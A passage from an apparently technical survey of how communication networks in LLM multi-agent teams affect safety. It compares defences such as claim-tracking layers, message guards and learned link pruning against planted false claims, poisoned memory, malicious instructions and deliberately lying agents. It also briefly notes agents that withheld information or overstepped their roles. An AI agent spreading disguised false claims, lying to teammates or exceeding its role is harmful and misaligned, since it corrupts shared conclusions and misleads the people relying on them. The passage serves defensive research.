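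Finally, a designer can divide a large team into groups and guard the links between them. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) states that agents should treat a colleague's message as a bounded contribution to their work, not as a trusted instruction. A guard applies this principle by checking the messages that cross a link. *INFA-Guard* (2026) includes a model that reads an agent's reply along with the messages the agent has received, and rewrites the reply to remove malicious or misleading content. The system was tested in randomly connected teams against attacks that used malicious instructions, tools and poisoned memory. These attacks succeeded less often with it than with the defences it was compared against. However, a guard that rewrites messages can also damage true ones. These tests also provide little evidence about grouping itself, which has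 the weakest support of the six approaches.

### Tracking where each claim came from

Xie and colleagues built a layer that sits between agents and checks their messages without changing the network. It works in four steps:

1. A small model splits each message into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own.
2. The layer compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It accepts claims that follow from the record, rejects those that contradict it, and marks the rest as uncertain.
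3. Depending on the mode, it sends uncertain claims on with a warning, or first checks them against outside evidence.
4. If it has rejected anything, it returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it deletes the rejected claims and sends the rest.

The record also stores who made each claim and which other claims depend on it, so an investigator can trace a false conclusion to its source.

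The researchers planted one false claim at the start of each run in MetaGPT (a chain), AutoGen (a complete network) and LangGraph (a star). They either stated the claim plainly or disguised it as company policy or an urgent security fix. The table compares the layer's three modes with three other defences. Its column for disguised claims averages the published results for the two disguises.

| Defence | Final result free of the claim, all attacks | Same, disguised claims only | Result both free of the claim and usable | Tokens per usable run | Seconds per usable run |
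|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 6% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Layer, uncertain claims sent on with a warning | 89% | 86% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Layer, checks uncertain claims from hubs | 93% | 90% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Layer, checks all uncertain claims | 94% | 93% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |
| AGrail, checks whole messages | 79% | 69% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard, checks who acts next | 76% | 68% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |

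According to the paper's summary, the layer prevented the final spread of the claim in at least 89% of runs. That figure is the average for the mode that uses the fewest resources. It includes the plainly inserted claims, which failed to spread to the final result in about 90% of these systems' runs even without a defence. The disguised claims are a better test because, without a defence, they reached the final result about 98% of the time. The layer stopped 86% to 93% of them, which is a large improvement. The worst single result was 58%, for the same mode in LangGraph against claims disguised as company policy. Checking the uncertain claims that came from hubs raised this to 86%.

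The last two defences in the table show why the usable column matters. They kept most results free of the false claim, but mainly by interrupting the work. Checking without intervening failed in the opposite way. When the researchers switched off the layer's power to block or return messages, the system still spent about 35,000 tokens per run on checking, but only 3% of results were free of the claim.

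These results may overstate how well the layer works, because it checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves. A team doing original research often has no such reference. The layer could also add a false claim to its confirmed record and then reject true claims that contradict it, much like a hub that trusts its own mistake. The attacks were deliberate deceptions, but the attacker acted only once and never adapted to the layer's responses.

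### Learning which links to keep

A program can also choose the links. *GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives every possible link a probability. The program draws a network from these probabilities, runs the team on a question with a known answer, and makes the links in successful networks more likely. The researchers tested this on teams of 2 to 14 agents, with half the agents in each team told to answer wrongly. After training, the teams did about as well as a single honest agent, but no better.

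Having liars make up half the team exceeds the classical limit of just under a third. GPTSwarm could cope with them because an answer key during training gave it evidence about the liars that the honest agents lacked. In a separate test without liars, a team of seven agents in different roles scored 2.1% above a single agent. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) recommends treating these two results separately, and reporting how much computation training takes and how many questions reuse the network. GPTSwarm's training against liars took 200 steps of four team runs each, or 800 runs. This doubles the total number of runs if the team then answers 800 questions, but adds only 1% if it answers 80,000.

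*Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a later method that uses a small training budget. In its published example, honest agents stopped reading messages from the fake agents, which is the direction that matters most for the spread of false answers. Some fake agents still received messages from honest ones.

*Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) introduces AgentPrune, a method for removing links from an existing network. AgentPrune learns a weight for each link over a few rounds, deletes the lowest-weighted links all at once, and keeps the remaining network for later work. The paper reports that adding it to two existing systems reduced token use by 28% to 73%. An attack on agents' role descriptions lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 78.4% in a complete network, but only from 84.7% to 83.9% in the pruned version.

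*G-Designer* (2024) generates a new network for each question from descriptions of the agents and the task. According to *CARD* (2026), a version trained while one agent was under attack learned to filter that agent out and lost only 1.24 points on programming problems and 3.33 on mathematics, but it generalized poorly once the agent recovered. A learned network reflects how agents behaved during training, so a dishonest agent that behaved well until training ended would presumably keep its links. When Shen and colleagues attacked one agent in their own learned networks, accuracy fell by 1.24%, compared with up to 11.8% in the chain and the tree.

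*Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learned pruning works better than random pruning. It re-tested GPTSwarm, AgentPrune and three similar methods with the same agents, prompts and starting networks, and compared each learned network with one that had lost the same amount of structure at random. On average, accuracy fell by 0.77 points with the learned networks and 0.44 points with the random ones. The larger drop is mostly due to one case, in which GPTSwarm removed a few links at a choke point in a chain of six agents and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 93.8% to 7.5%. Without GPTSwarm, the learned methods raised accuracy by an average of 0.23 points, while random pruning lowered it by 0.52, but this difference is still within the usual variation between runs.

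The same re-test found that AgentPrune usually raised the number of prompt tokens, because it adds a final agent that reads every agent's final output. This can use more tokens than deleting links saves. The re-test used only small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether learned pruning beats random pruning against lying agents. Shen and colleagues found that networks from AgentPrune and a related method balanced the spread of errors and right answers no better than moderately dense random networks. For ordinary work, rewriting the agents' prompts may be a better use of effort. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) reports that learning the links mostly saved computation, while improving the prompts contributed more to accuracy.

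A newer method, from *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), tests links one at a time. It blocks a link, runs the team again, and measures how much the score falls and how much more the answers vary. These results are used to train a small model to predict which links matter, so later teams don't need the repeated runs. The method was tested on networks from four other methods. It cut tokens by 20% to 26% and raised average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points, though accuracy fell in 7 of the 24 combinations of method and test.

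This approach can lead a designer to remove backup routes that would help contain faults. If two links carry the same evidence to the deciding agent, blocking either one changes nothing because the other still delivers it, so both links score zero and become candidates for removal. A backup route makes a difference only when something goes wrong, so a designer who wants to keep such routes has to include faults in the runs that produce the scores or exempt the routes from pruning.

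### Diagnosing a failure from the network's shape

After a failure, knowing the type of network can help investigators decide where to look first. Liu and colleagues compared 851 records of team runs and found that the typical problems differed by network type. Agents in pipelines more often withheld information or ignored what they received, while centralized teams had more trouble checking the result. In teams with a shared message pool, agents drifted from the specification. In additional records of decentralized teams, agents overstepped their roles.

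Their tool, MAScope, first infers the network from the record of a run. It then gives an LLM judge the network's type, a description of that type's typical problems, and how often each of Cemri and colleagues' 14 kinds of failure occurs in it. The researchers scored the judge by F1, which combines the share of failures it finds with the share of its findings that are right, and averaged the scores over the 14 kinds. The maximum score is 1. The network information raised the score from 0.173 to 0.350 when a small model was the judge, and from 0.372 to 0.399 when a larger model was. Over 1,000 runs of one system, the small model with MAScope would cost about 6% as much as the larger model.

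Much of that gain may not come from the network. In the main data, every pipeline was ChatDev, every centralized team was Magentic, and every shared pool was MetaGPT, so telling the judge the type of network also told it which system's usual failures to expect. On other records with planted faults, the small model improved only from 0.304 to 0.321 and the larger one from 0.320 to 0.356. The tool also identifies the kind of failure, not the agent responsible, although its title suggests that it can "find the fault". Yu and colleagues' method, which follows an error from step to step, comes closer to finding the responsible agent.

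The interventions differ in what the researchers tested them against:

| Intervention | Faults in the tests | Accidental or dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-tracking layer | one planted false claim, often disguised | dishonest, but not adaptive |
| INFA-Guard | malicious instructions, tools and memory | dishonest |
| GPTSwarm and its active-learning successor | agents that deliberately mislead | dishonest |
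| AgentPrune | altered role descriptions, replaced outputs | dishonest |
| G-Designer, as tested in *CARD* | one attacked agent | dishonest |
| Shen and colleagues' learned networks | hostile instructions in one agent | dishonest |
| MAScope | natural failures and planted faults | accidental only |
| Li and colleagues' link tests | none planted | neither |

### A six-agent research team

Suppose six agents, A to F, are researching whether a drug lowers blood pressure. Each reads different trials, and all six need every finding before they write their conclusions. The designer is considering three networks. The first is a star with A as the hub. The second is a ring, where each agent has two neighbours. In the third, A, B and C form one fully linked group and D, E and F another, with guarded links from A to D and from B to E. Each guard is a separate model that can open the original trial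 reports.

The star needs ten messages, five reports to A and five replies. In the other two networks, agents can also receive each relayed finding by a second route. Delivering findings by both routes in the ring takes 48 messages if everyone sends at every step, because findings must travel up to four links in both directions. Agents that waited and bundled their findings could do it in 18 messages, but over nine steps. The two groups need 24 messages. Everyone first shares with the two others in their group (12 messages), then the groups swap findings over both guarded links (4), and A, B, D and E pass on what they received to the rest of their groups (8).

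The table assumes that an agent relying on a false claim drops it with probability 0.3 in each round. The claim then tends to multiply if the adoption probability exceeds 0.3 divided by the spectral radius.

| | Star | Ring | Two guarded groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Messages for a full exchange | 10 in 2 steps | 48 in 4 steps | 24 in 3 steps |
| Fewest separate routes between two members | 1 | 2 | 2 |
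| Spectral radius | 2.24 | 2.00 | 2.73 without guards, 2.14 if they stop 80% of false claims |
| Adoption probability above which a claim grows | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.11 without guards, 0.14 with them |
| After losing A | five isolated agents | a chain of five | groups still joined through B and E |

Without guards, the two groups have the worst threshold of the three. Even perfect guards could only lower the spectral radius to 2, the value for a single group of three. So guards don't stop a claim from spreading within a group, but they may confine it to three agents, leaving the other three able to reach an independent conclusion.

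That benefit shrinks each time a false claim is sent across. If each guard misses 20% of false claims and their misses are independent, a claim sent once over each of two links has a 36% chance of getting past at least one guard, compared with 20% for a single link. Two more rounds raise the chance to 74% if the guards check the claim afresh each time. Guards should therefore keep a record of the claims they reject, so that they can block repeats.

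With two routes, the groups can notice that a relay has changed a finding, but they can't always tell which version is right. A third guarded link, from C to F, would give every pair of members three separate routes. Three routes are enough to guarantee agreement despite one liar when messages are unsigned, if the agents follow the classical procedure and the guards never hold back an honest message. But the guards would then have to pass on even claims they distrust, which defeats much of their purpose. Signing the messages avoids this problem because two routes are then enough.

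Dividing a team also weakens filters that discard suspicious messages. Lee and colleagues describe a network as *r*-robust if, for any two separate sets of members, someone in at least one set has *r* or more neighbours outside it. The complete network of six agents is 3-robust, and it remains so if one agent loses two of its five links. The two groups are only 1-robust, with or without the third link, because each agent has at most one neighbour in the other group. If everyone discards the message that differs most from their own view, the groups may never settle their disagreement.

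For this team, the star is a reasonable choice if A is reliable and a wrong conclusion is easy to fix. The ring is a poor choice here because it needs many more messages or much more time than the two groups to provide the same number of routes. The two groups make sense if the guards can check claims against the trials. If they can't, the two extra links mainly help errors spread.

### Where the choices conflict

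How many links a team should have depends partly on whether it faces accidents or manipulation. *ResMAS* (2026) gave each agent some chance of responding randomly in every round. The researchers expected more agents and links to make a team more tolerant of these failures because they add redundancy. A hierarchical network also withstood the failures better than a centralized one with the same number of agents and links. Random responses rarely support each other, but a liar repeats the same falsehood and argues for it. In *NetSafe*, a liar did more damage from a well-connected position. A team that reads only its owner's files can therefore have more links than one that reads web pages or strangers' email, where anyone may have planted a message.

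Keeping agents apart conflicts with pooling what they know. If every agent can see the whole problem, having them answer separately and then vote is a strong default. If each sees only part of it, as in the drug example, they have to talk, but they can exchange evidence before anyone proposes a conclusion. This keeps an early opinion from influencing how the others interpret their trials. When agents are searching for a better design, they can work separately for a while and then share what they have found, provided they begin from different starting points.

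A reliable test resolves several of these conflicts. When agents can run the code or look up the figure, they can easily reject a false claim, so broad sharing does less harm and a single hub that can run the test may be enough. Without a test, repetition can make a false claim look well supported. The designer then needs to know how many original sources a claim comes from, which is a reason to record its history even if nobody blocks it.

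Guards and checks also take time, and the right amount depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In Xie and colleagues' tests, moving from the lightest mode to the strictest raised the share of clean, usable results from 88% to 93% and nearly tripled the number of tokens used. That gain is worth the extra tokens when an agent is about to transfer money, but not when it is writing a draft that a person will read anyway. A team that does both kinds of work could use the lightest mode for most messages and the strictest for claims that lead to an irreversible action.
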